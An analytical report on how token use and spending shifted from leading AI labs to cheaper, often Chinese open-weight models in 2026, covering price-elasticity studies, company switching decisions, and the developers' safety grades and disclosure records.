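On average, a token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model. At that ratio, open-weight developers would need 89% of the tokens to collect half of the spending. With the 70% they reached by October, they would collect about 23%.

For a single developer with very low prices, the gap is wider still. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed more tokens than any other model on Vercel's gateway, nearly a fifth of the total, at about a sixteenth of the average price. A fifth divided by sixteen is a little over 1% of spending. If a developer at a sixteenth of its competitors' average price had 60% of all tokens, it would have about 9% of the spending:

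$$\frac{0.60 \times \tfrac{1}{16}}{0.60 \times \tfrac{1}{16} + 0.40} \approx 0.086$$

In July, Anthropic had 30% of the tokens but 65% of the spending, because its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as other developers' tokens.

OpenRouter has the same split. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Writing software to a given plan is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, at 16.2% of the total. According to 陈, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending in that category, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

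Token share is the better guide to how much work now runs on models with weaker safeguards, although a million tokens of repeated code count the same as a million tokens of medical advice. Spending share is the better guide to whether the leading labs are losing revenue that could pay for safety work. Headlines about Chinese models taking over most AI use are usually based on tokens, so they are weak evidence about the labs' revenue.

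### Cards, surveys, downloads and apps

Ramp issues payment cards to businesses and can see which AI companies they pay. Card data record real purchases and cover many firms that would never use a router, but they capture very little of this shift. A company that moves 90% of its tokens to DeepSeek and keeps a few Claude subscriptions still shows up as an Anthropic customer. If it buys the DeepSeek model from an American host, as Lindy does, the payment goes to the host. Ramp's customers are also mostly American, and Ramp sells tools for cutting spending, so it benefits when businesses worry about their AI bills.

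Surveys of enterprise buyers can reach companies that buy directly from a lab or run models on their own servers. But managers answer from memory about tools that other people in the company chose, and the surveys usually count companies or budgets instead of tokens. Some sponsors also have a stake in the results. For example, Menlo Ventures, which publishes one of the best-known surveys, is a large investor in Anthropic.

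Downloads are probably the worst measure of usage. Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, counts how often people or programs fetch the files. One download can serve a million customers, and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts. The larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month, yet no gpt-oss model was in OpenRouter's top ten in late October or early December 2026. Closed models have no downloads, so the count can't be used to compare them with open ones. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models being popular.

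People who use consumer apps such as ChatGPT or Gemini pay a flat subscription or nothing, rather than a price per token, so the price gap has little direct effect on them. The gateways' data excludes this use. Because it is a large part of what people do with AI, leaving it out makes the shift look bigger than it is across AI use as a whole. Counting app users is also flawed, because it gives someone who asks one question a month the same weight as someone who works with the app all day.

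Lab revenue is the broadest of these measures for the leading labs because it covers both subscriptions and direct business sales. It is a poor measure for open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek, because most spending on DeepSeek's models goes to other companies that host them. OpenAI and Anthropic also have reason to present their revenue favorably, because they are preparing to go public.

### Did the leading labs lose use, or only share?

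In the August example above, open-weight models had 56% of the tokens. Their share could rise to 66% in two ways. Customers could move 10 million tokens from closed models to open ones, which would cut closed developers' revenue by 23%. Or customers could send about 29 million new tokens to open models and keep their existing usage the same, which would not reduce closed developers' revenue.

Vercel's data are enough to separate changes in share from changes in actual use for one month. Its total volume rose 59% between June and July, so multiplying each share by the total for its month gives an index of actual use.

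| | June tokens | July tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gateway | 100 | 159 | +59% |
| Anthropic | 32 | 47 | +48% |
| Google | 24 | 17 | −29% |
| DeepSeek | 23 | 40 | +76% |

Anthropic's share of usage fell by two points, but its usage grew by about half and its share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. Google's usage did fall, and its share of the gateway's tokens dropped from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, with most of the lost share going to DeepSeek. Google's losses were concentrated in personal assistants and similar consumer products.

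The figures for the following months are less reassuring for the labs. If models outside Vercel's open-weight group fell from 64% of tokens in July to 44% in August, total volume would have had to grow by 45% to keep usage of those models level. Total volume grew by 29% in June and 59% in July, so their usage could have risen or fallen in August. To keep it level through the drop below 30% that heise online reported in October, total volume would have had to more than double since July.

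On OpenRouter, the American models in the top nine processed 12% fewer tokens in the November week than in the September one, while the platform as a whole grew 65%. That count leaves out any American model that slipped to tenth place, so total usage of American models may not have fallen. Over a longer period it has clearly grown. In late November 2025, all the models on OpenRouter together processed 7.2 trillion tokens a week. A year later, the three American models in the top nine processed 19.2 trillion, and by early December Claude Opus 5.5 alone was at 9.8 trillion.

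Spending on the leading labs has held up better than their share of tokens. OpenRouter users spent more on Anthropic's models than on Google's throughout 2026 until 30 November, when Google, another leading lab, moved ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Outside OpenRouter, Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in October, though less fast than before, as Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI*. Most likely, the leading labs' total usage kept growing through 2026, while cheaper developers took a large part of the growth in overall usage. Some leading labs' usage fell in some markets, as Google's did on Vercel. The trend since August is too uncertain to rule out a wider decline in the tokens that businesses send to closed models through routers.

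Usage of cheap models can grow without reducing usage of leading labs' models. When the price of processing a document falls by 90%, for example, a company may process ten times as many documents. This extra use doesn't reduce other developers' revenue, but it can still cause harm if the model has weak safeguards.

### Chinese developers and other cheap ones

Much of the reporting groups models as Chinese or American, which is a rough proxy for the strength of their developers' safety practices and a poor proxy for price.

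Some Chinese models are no longer very cheap. On Vercel in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, yet they accounted for nearly all of the growth in open-weight spending that month. DeepSeek gained many more tokens than Moonshot and Z.ai, but at such low prices that its share of spending barely moved. Moonshot and Z.ai began to take the agent and coding work that earns the leading labs their money.

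Much cheap usage still stays with American developers. OpenAI's average price per token on Vercel fell by 42% in July because 85% of its added volume went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Customers who move from an expensive OpenAI model to Nano save money without changing developers. Anthropic had no comparably cheap model that month, so its customers had to switch developers to save much money. Claude Haiku 5.5 has since given them an alternative, and it was tenth in OpenRouter's daily ranking in early December.

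In the year to November 2025, open-weight developers outside China had a slightly larger share of OpenRouter usage than Chinese ones, 13.7% compared with 13%. By late 2026, the Chinese developers were far ahead. Seven of the ten most-used models in early December were Chinese, and the only open-weight model from elsewhere was Nvidia's free Nemotron.

xAI is a case that a count of Chinese models misses entirely. It is American and sells closed models, and it has a failing grade in the AI Safety Index. In late 2025 its Grok Code Fast 1 processed more tokens than any other reasoning model on OpenRouter, even without counting the period when xAI gave it away. Aubakirova and colleagues put its rise down partly to competitive pricing. A customer who moved from Claude to Grok at that time went to a developer with much weaker safety practice, and would appear in the statistics as loyal to American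 closed models.

Some usage cannot be attributed to any developer. Space Bunny Alpha, whose developer had not identified itself, ranked third on OpenRouter in the thirty days to late October, with 46.9 trillion tokens. Usage of derivative models such as Thomson-1 is similarly hard to attribute.

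## How far price explains the switching

In the summer of 2025, open-weight models already cost a small fraction of what closed models did, but most customers still bought closed models. The large shift in token usage came in 2026, when the price gap was about as wide as it had been a year earlier, so price alone can't explain the timing. Price does seem to explain why some companies switched once a cheap model could do their work, and economists have tried to measure how strong this effect is.

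### What an elasticity measures

Economists measure price sensitivity with elasticities. A product's *own-price elasticity* is the percentage change in its use when its price rises by 1%. A *cross-price elasticity* is the percentage change in a product's use when another product's price rises by 1%.

Suppose a cheap model and a leading lab's model each process 100 million tokens a day, and the cheap model's price falls by 10%.

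| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.90 | −10% |
| Cheap model's use (million tokens) | 100 | 108 | +8% |
| Lab model's use (million tokens) | 100 | 98 | −2% |

The cheap model's own-price elasticity is 8 divided by −10, or −0.8. The cross-price elasticity is −2 divided by −10, or 0.2. The cheap model gained 8 million tokens, but only 2 million of them came from the lab. The rest came from other models or from work that nobody would have given to an AI at the old price. The concern that low prices pull use away from the leading labs applies only to those 2 million tokens, so it depends on the cross-price elasticity, but most studies estimate only the own-price elasticity.

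### Estimates from OpenRouter

The published estimates all use OpenRouter data, because OpenRouter shows prices and usage for hundreds of models in one place. Two come from studies cited earlier, by Aubakirova and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) reran the regressions from Demirer and colleagues on fuller data. The fourth estimate is from Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*.

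| Study | What it compares | Own-price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | different models | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | hosts of the same open-weight model | −1.11 |
| Borri and colleagues | the same, with data to April 2026 | +0.28, not distinguishable from zero |
| Lisk | groups of models, by developer and tier | −0.78 |

The ideal experiment would change one model's price at random and watch what customers do. Nobody has published one, and the estimates differ so much because each study uses a different substitute for it.

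Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the average price of each model against its total use, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line to the points. The line is nearly flat: a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model sold at a tenth of the price would get 12 to 17% more use. But the line compares different models, which differ in more than price, so it doesn't show how much use one model would gain by cutting its price. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small and fairly old model from Alibaba, and had about 9,000 times the use.

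A demand curve shows how the use of a product changes with its price while everything else stays the same. On this chart, quality changes along with price, and good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which hides the effect of price. The true elasticity is almost certainly larger in magnitude than 0.07. Aubakirova and colleagues disclaim any causal analysis but still conclude that demand is fairly insensitive to price, which the chart can't support.

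Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing hosts that sell the same model. If two hosts sell the same DeepSeek model and one cuts its price on a Tuesday, the model's quality can't explain why that host's traffic rises that day. They regressed the logarithm of each host's daily tokens on the logarithm of its price, along with its speed and the longest text it accepts, using about 32,500 daily observations from 2025. The elasticity was −0.55 when they adjusted only for the date, and −1.08 when they adjusted for the model. Their preferred version also adjusts for each model's total demand on each day and for each host's usual popularity, and gives −1.11 with a standard error of 0.22. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10% would sell roughly 11 or 12% more tokens.

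That result looks fragile. Borri and colleagues used OpenRouter's own records under licence, whereas Demirer and colleagues scraped public pages. They found similar values for the two simpler versions of the estimate (−0.45 and −1.17), but the preferred version gave +0.28. Its t-statistic of 0.79 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.4 to 1.0, which includes a mild response to price but excludes −1.11. There are reasons to expect such estimates to be unreliable. OpenRouter's software often picks the host itself, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm rather than from customers. Li and colleagues also found that hosts of the same model differ a good deal in speed, compatibility and the length of text they accept, but much less in list price, so a cheaper host may simply be worse.

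Even a solid estimate of this kind would be weak evidence about the leading labs. A customer who leaves one host of V4 Flash for a cheaper one is still using DeepSeek's model. Hosts of identical weights are also about the closest substitutes in this market, so customers should respond less to a price difference between Claude and DeepSeek than to one between two sellers of DeepSeek.

### Open and closed models as nearly separate markets

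Lisk's study, from New York University's business school, comes closest to answering this question because it estimates how much use moves between open-weight and closed models. It covers 27 weeks, from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026, and the 53 models that reached OpenRouter's weekly top 30 at least once.

Developers almost never change a model's price after launch. Only 0.02% of the price variation in Lisk's data came from changes to individual models' prices, which is too little to show how customers respond to price. Lisk therefore combined the models into 20 products by developer and tier (flagship, balanced or value). Google's value models, for example, form one product, whose price is the average that its customers pay per token. That average changes when a new model joins the group or customers switch between its models, so changes in products' own prices account for 23% of the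 variation. However, some of this price movement results from customers' choices. If Google's customers move towards the cheapest model in the group, the group's price falls even though Google hasn't cut any prices.

Lisk then fitted a *nested logit*, a standard model of how customers choose among products that fall into groups, here open-weight and closed:

$$\ln s_{jt} - \ln s_{0t} = \alpha \ln p_{jt} + \sigma \ln s_{j|g,t} + \beta X_{jt} + \delta_t + \xi_{jt}$$

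The left side compares product *j*'s market share in week *t* with the share of the outside option, which is anything customers could do instead of using these products on OpenRouter. On the right, $p$ is the product's price and $s_{j|g}$ is its share within its own group. $X$ includes its score on LM Arena (a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better), whether it is open-weight, and whether it is the latest release. The last two terms cover market-wide changes in a given week and unobserved factors.

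The most important number here is $\sigma$, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the groups have no effect, and customers who leave a DeepSeek model choose closed models in proportion to those models' popularity. Near 1, customers switch almost entirely within their group. Lisk estimates $\sigma$ at 0.78, with a standard error of 0.046, and the price coefficient $\alpha$ at −0.211.

Price and popularity influence each other, so Lisk used only the part of each price that is predictable from the surrounding competition, such as the number of rivals and the quality scores of the developer's other models. This works if those factors affect use only through price and the product's place in its group, which is debatable because a developer with several strong models may win customers by reputation.

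The resulting own-price elasticity is about −0.78. Among the ten most-used products, a 10% price cut on one product reduces use of another in the same group (open-weight or closed) by about 1.3%, and use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. The first effect is 14.9 times the second, with a 95% range of 10 to 49. At these elasticities, even a tenfold price cut on a typical open-weight product would reduce a closed product's use by only about 2%. Elasticities fitted to small price changes are a poor guide to one that large, but the figure shows how weak price competition between the groups was.

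The ratio is more robust than the elasticity, though it also depends on the assumed market size. Lisk had to guess that size and set it at twice the use seen on OpenRouter. At one and a half times, the own-price elasticity becomes −1.10 and the ratio hardly changes. At two and a half times, the ratio jumps to 52, and at three times the model breaks down because $\sigma$ exceeds 1. Using only weeks in which a product's line-up of models stayed the same changes little. An elasticity smaller than 1 in absolute value is odd for a business that wants profit, because it could raise its price and collect more money while serving fewer tokens. Lisk suggests that developers are deliberately charging too little to win customers early, though the data can't test that.

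Lisk's result is mixed evidence for the claim that price competition moves usage toward developers with weaker safety practices. Up to February 2026, cheap open-weight models seem to have competed on price mainly with one another, and to have taken little usage from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google by being cheaper. But whether a developer's models are open or closed is a poor guide to its safety practices, as xAI's closed models show. xAI was among the three largest developers in Lisk's data, and a customer who moved from Claude to Grok to save money stayed inside the closed group, where Lisk finds that price matters much more.

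Lisk's data also end before the largest shift, and before DeepSeek released V4, the family of models that Lindy moved to. Open-weight models averaged 25% of tokens over Lisk's 27 weeks, but Borri and colleagues put them at 48% by the week of 13 April 2026. An elasticity describes choices among the products on sale at the time. Once a cheap model can write emails as well as Claude, the two become closer substitutes, and customers who used to ignore the price difference may start to act on it. In Lisk's equation, the effect of one product's price on usage in the other group also grows with the product's share of the whole market. It equals 0.211 times that share, which averaged about 4% for the leading products, so the effect was about 0.008. At the 38% of OpenRouter's tokens that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached in November, it would be about 0.08, which is still weak.

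### Why a sixfold gap was not enough in 2025

Usage also responded weakly to price in the summer of 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter from May to September of that year, at an average of six times the price of open models. Open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions.

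A 10% difference in quality might justify a higher price, so Nagle and Yue looked for cases where quality couldn't justify it. Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the science test and a coding test, and it cost 18 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Across all models with the same price and scores, open ones were used 63 to 88% less than closed ones. The $25 billion figure that MIT Sloan reports comes from Nagle and Yue's estimate of what customers could have saved by always picking the better and cheaper open model.

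These comparisons are between different models, so they share the weakness of the chart by Aubakirova and colleagues. Nagle and Yue call their regressions descriptive, and they list possible explanations without claiming to know which is right. Some are good reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, the cost of rewriting prompts tuned to one model, or wanting an established supplier to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Others are mistakes: Nagle and Yue met companies that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese-trained model on their own servers could send their queries abroad.

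If customers stayed with closed models because those were better in ways that tests miss, the split in usage should stay constant as long as the price gap does. If they stayed out of habit or ignorance, they would leave gradually as they learned of the savings, and a surge a year later would be the delayed effect of an old price gap. Habit played some part, since Nagle and Yue point out that some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model and hadn't done so.

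By 2026, open models were also catching up faster, and bills were growing even where prices weren't. Open models took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's score on the science test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model uses outside tools, a sign that it is working as an agent, accounted for almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 and about half by April 2026. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company had spent its AI budget for the year in one quarter, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). A tenfold difference in price is much harder to ignore on a monthly bill of $500,000 than on one of $500.

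### Switching or new use

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines how use of rival models on OpenRouter changed when a popular new model arrived, to see whether new models take use from rivals or bring new work to AI. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped at once, while use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta hardly changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash became the most-used model in its comparison group without any visible drop in use of the others.

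Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found the same pattern for xAI's heavily subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, which won a very large share within a week of its launch in August 2025. Use of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, kept growing as before.

These case studies assume that nothing else affected usage in the weeks around a launch, which is unlikely on a platform whose daily tokens rose about fivefold between January and April 2025. In a market growing that fast, a model can lose existing customers to a rival while its total usage still rises. The studies are better evidence that launches didn't cause sudden large losses than that they caused no losses at all.

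Business spending up to July 2026 looks similar. Ramp, the card company, found that 6.1% of its customers that buy AI were paying for platforms that host open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had not yet seen spending on OpenAI or Anthropic fall, Fortune reports. He did see customers avoiding the most expensive model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. He argues that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Customers who are sensitive to price in this way can switch from Fable to Opus and stay with Anthropic.

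### Which work moved and which stayed

Individual companies say more about their reasons than token counts can. The table draws on NPR and Fortune.

| Company | Work | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | emails and calendars | from Claude to DeepSeek V4 | cost |
| Thomson Reuters | document review | from Claude to its own model, built on Qwen | cost and specialisation |
| Harvey | complex legal work | from customised closed models to its own, built on Kimi K3 | better results |
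| Comment.io | writing its own software | stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI | a cheap model's mistakes |

Lindy is the clearest case of a company switching because of price. Flo Crivello, who runs it, told NPR that Anthropic was Lindy's largest expense, ahead of the payroll for more than two dozen employees. Lindy looked for another model because of price, but it could switch only because V4 was good enough at email.

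By contrast, a low price per token was probably not the main attraction for Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. It used to customise models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it built its new model on Kimi K3, one of the more expensive open-weight models. Kimi K3 gave Harvey a strong model that it could train further itself. Harvey says the result beat Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the original Kimi K3 on long legal tasks. For Thomson Reuters, both customisation and price matter. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, argues that a company can start from a strong open model, specialise it deeply, and get a capable system for less money.

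Comment.io, a startup only weeks old when NPR spoke to it, makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, said that saving a few dollars wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. But the company buys AI through monthly subscriptions that include tokens at a steep discount, and for a customer like this the real price gap is much smaller than the gap in list prices. Gordner expects the discount to end, and the company would then look seriously at Chinese and open models.

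The work that moved is mostly repetitive, done in large volumes and easy to check. Victor Su-Ortiz of MiniMax, which sells cheap models, similarly says routine coding can go to a model like his company's, while research and difficult reasoning may still need the best one. OpenRouter's records from late 2025 broadly fit this pattern. Customers used the highest-scoring models for programming and science, and the lowest-scoring for translation and trivia. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and 17 cents for translation. Legal work averaged 16 cents, so some of it was running on cheap models well before Harvey and Thomson Reuters made their announcements.

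Companies also tend to move all at once. Demirer and colleagues found that on Microsoft's Azure in mid-2025, about half of business customers used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one. A company like that moves a whole product once the saving justifies weeks of testing, rather than shifting 1% of its tokens whenever a rival's price falls by 1%. Elasticities estimated from daily or weekly changes miss most of these moves, which is another reason to think they understate the effect a large and lasting price gap can have.

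### Reasons other than price

Customisation is the best documented cause of switching besides price, because Harvey and Thomson Reuters both built their models on published weights. Cost and customisation are hard to separate, since a company that specialises a small model for one job also gets a model that is cheap to run.

Fortune lists control over data among the attractions of open-weight models, because a company that runs a model itself can be surer that nobody uses its data to train a competing product. The same concern keeps other customers away from Chinese models, sometimes because they confuse where a developer trained a model with where a host runs it, a mistake that Nagle and Yue describe.

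Access is a newer concern. In 2026 the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds. Few customers can have depended on Fable 5, since it made up a small share of Anthropic's sales, but a company in Germany or Brazil now has some reason to keep a model that no government can switch off. Developers' own usage limits could also push customers elsewhere. Fradkin suggests that limited capacity may cap any one developer's market share, and Google did cap requests when it first released Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter. Nobody has measured how many customers have left a leading lab for either reason.

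## What cheaper developers test and disclose about safety

Lindy and Harvey switched for different reasons, but both now rely on models trained by DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish far less about safety than Anthropic or OpenAI. That doesn't prove they do less safety work, because a company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results. Most of the evidence on cheaper developers concerns what they publish, so it is better evidence of their openness than of their models' safety.

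### Nine companies' grades

The broadest comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then gave letter grades in their areas of expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain grades.

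The "risk assessment" category covers how a company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders take part. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, real incidents and military use. "Safety frameworks" covers the company's written rules for dangerous models, and "existential safety" covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. "Governance" covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers, and "information sharing" covers openness with the public and governments.

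| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
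| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores use the American scale, on which an A is 4.0. One passage of the institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade, so the C in the institute's scorecard is correct.

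The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so the grades don't follow nationality. No company does well. The three leading labs average 2.3 and the three Chinese developers 0.7, so the leaders are about as far below an A as they are above the Chinese group. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have each dropped a full or partial grade, and only Meta has improved.

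The index also omits much of the market. The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, the voting site, on 11 April 2026, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi have no grade. Of the five developers that led OpenRouter's ranking in July, only DeepSeek and Z.ai have one. DeepSeek had fallen out of Arena's top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced AI. DeepSeek's V4 models came out after the selection date. But DeepSeek leads OpenRouter by a wide margin, so much of the cheap usage there runs on models from a developer with a failing grade.

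### How far the grades measure practice

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Its panel found little of substance to assess at any of the three Chinese developers and gave all three an F in risk assessment. A company that tested well but published nothing would have received the same grade.

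The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to publish, since outsiders can run benchmarks on any model they can reach. The gap is much smaller in this domain, where Z.ai and Alibaba have a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta. This suggests that Chinese developers are further behind in openness than in how their models behave. But the domain also counts lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users' suicides. Companies with more users are likely to face more such cases, so part of the narrowing comes from the leaders' size. Tests that government bodies run on the models are better evidence of behaviour.

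Some of the index's 37 items are also easier for a Western company to satisfy. They include reporting to a process run by the G7, to which China doesn't belong, and signing the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Another is answering the institute's questionnaire, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. To offset this kind of bias, the institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. The panel's views also matter, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

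Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, since customers who hold the weights can build in the controls they need. The complaint is partly fair for the item on whether a company stops users from fine-tuning away its safeguards, because a developer can't do that once it has published the weights. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, which any company can write, or how OpenAI, which also publishes weights, got a C.

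### 31 of 857 releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked only at whether companies published safety test results, but covered far more models. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The nine include Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent, which the index leaves out, but not Xiaomi.

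| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result that readers can match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no such result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The third row is the total minus the other rows. The timing of tests matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw released weights if a later test goes badly.

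The 3.6% figure may make the companies' safety reporting look worse than it is. The nine companies average 95 releases each, which suggests that the count includes many small models and minor variants. If each company had published a thorough safety report for one flagship a year from 2024 to 2026, the total would be 27 reports, or 3.2% of releases. The figure could therefore be about this low even if Chinese developers documented every important model. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

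SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure has no baseline. American labs skip reports too. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A like-for-like count would cover what each developer had published by launch about its most capable and most used models. The index's risk assessment domain comes fairly close because it covers only flagship models. The leading labs got a C+ in that domain and the Chinese developers got an F. So the difference in disclosure is real, but the 3.6% figure is a poor measure of its size.

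When a developer publishes no safety results, that is some evidence that it ran no tests, since a developer with good results has a reason to show them to customers. But Chinese companies do take part in tests whose results stay mostly private. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of CAICT, a state-linked research institute that recruits companies through an industry alliance. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but most of the reported results don't name the model, so the disclosures don't help customers choose one.

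### Commitments and frameworks

Z.ai is the only Chinese company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised, among other things, to publish a framework for handling severe risks. As of the February 2025 deadline, a tracker had found no evidence that Z.ai had acted in any of the five areas it checked, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). More than a year later, Z.ai still had no framework. Mistral also signed and has none.

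None of the three Chinese developers in the index has published a framework, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all have. The panel gave some credit to developers that had signed safety commitments, although one member called these pledges generic. It also credited Alibaba and Z.ai with having dedicated safety teams.

Chinese developers have done more since the index's evidence closed in June. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several steps from the autumn:

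- Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek had an outside evaluator study the risk of people losing control of V4 Pro.
- Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

These steps are fairly concrete, but each has limits as evidence. The outside assessment covers V4 Pro, but most of DeepSeek's OpenRouter customers use V4.1 Flash. Alibaba may have commercial reasons for keeping its best model closed. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards in the following days, so whether its card arrived "by launch" depends on which date counts as the launch. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse (Chang,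 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). Once the weights are public, such gaps in a model's knowledge tend to last longer than trained refusals.

Z.ai has promised more on safety than it has done, though that may be changing. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company would commit around 10 billion yuan, about $1.5 billion, to interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers. The letter came during a share sale that raised about $4 billion, so it was partly a message to investors, and it only announced a plan. The release of GLM-5.3 in August is better evidence of a change in practice. The model was the best available on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, and Z.ai said it had found nearly 2,500 real ones. Z.ai therefore released it in stages, first in its own coding products,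 then to selected security partners, then to paying programmers, and only afterwards as weights.

However, Z.ai's announcement set the release of the weights for two weeks after launch. Inferential Gap argues that the company should not have set a date, because the stages are meant to establish whether the model is safe to publish. Z.ai also didn't say whether its testers would try to remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI's testers did with gpt-oss. The weights of GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper version, were public twelve days after the announcement.

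Chinese research on AI safety has also grown, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a database kept by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and reported in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The same source gives a rough guess of between 50 and a few hundred a month for English-speaking countries. The Chinese papers are evidence of expertise in the country, much of it in universities, but only indirect evidence of what a company does before a release.

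### Chinese rules and exported weights

Chinese developers face binding rules at home that American ones mostly don't. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a safety assessment and file its service with regulators before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around China's main AI conference, regulators have concentrated on information security and what models write, and most leading Chinese labs treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

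These rules cover a different set of dangers from the leading labs' frameworks, which concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. They also apply to services, not to files. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China and exempt developers who offer none there. If Lindy runs V4 Flash on American servers for American customers, no Chinese regulator has any say over it. (European law reaches further. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that foreign developers place on the European market, including open-weight ones, though many of those have lighter duties.)

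What a foreign customer gets from Chinese safety work depends on whether the protection is part of the model or part of the service.

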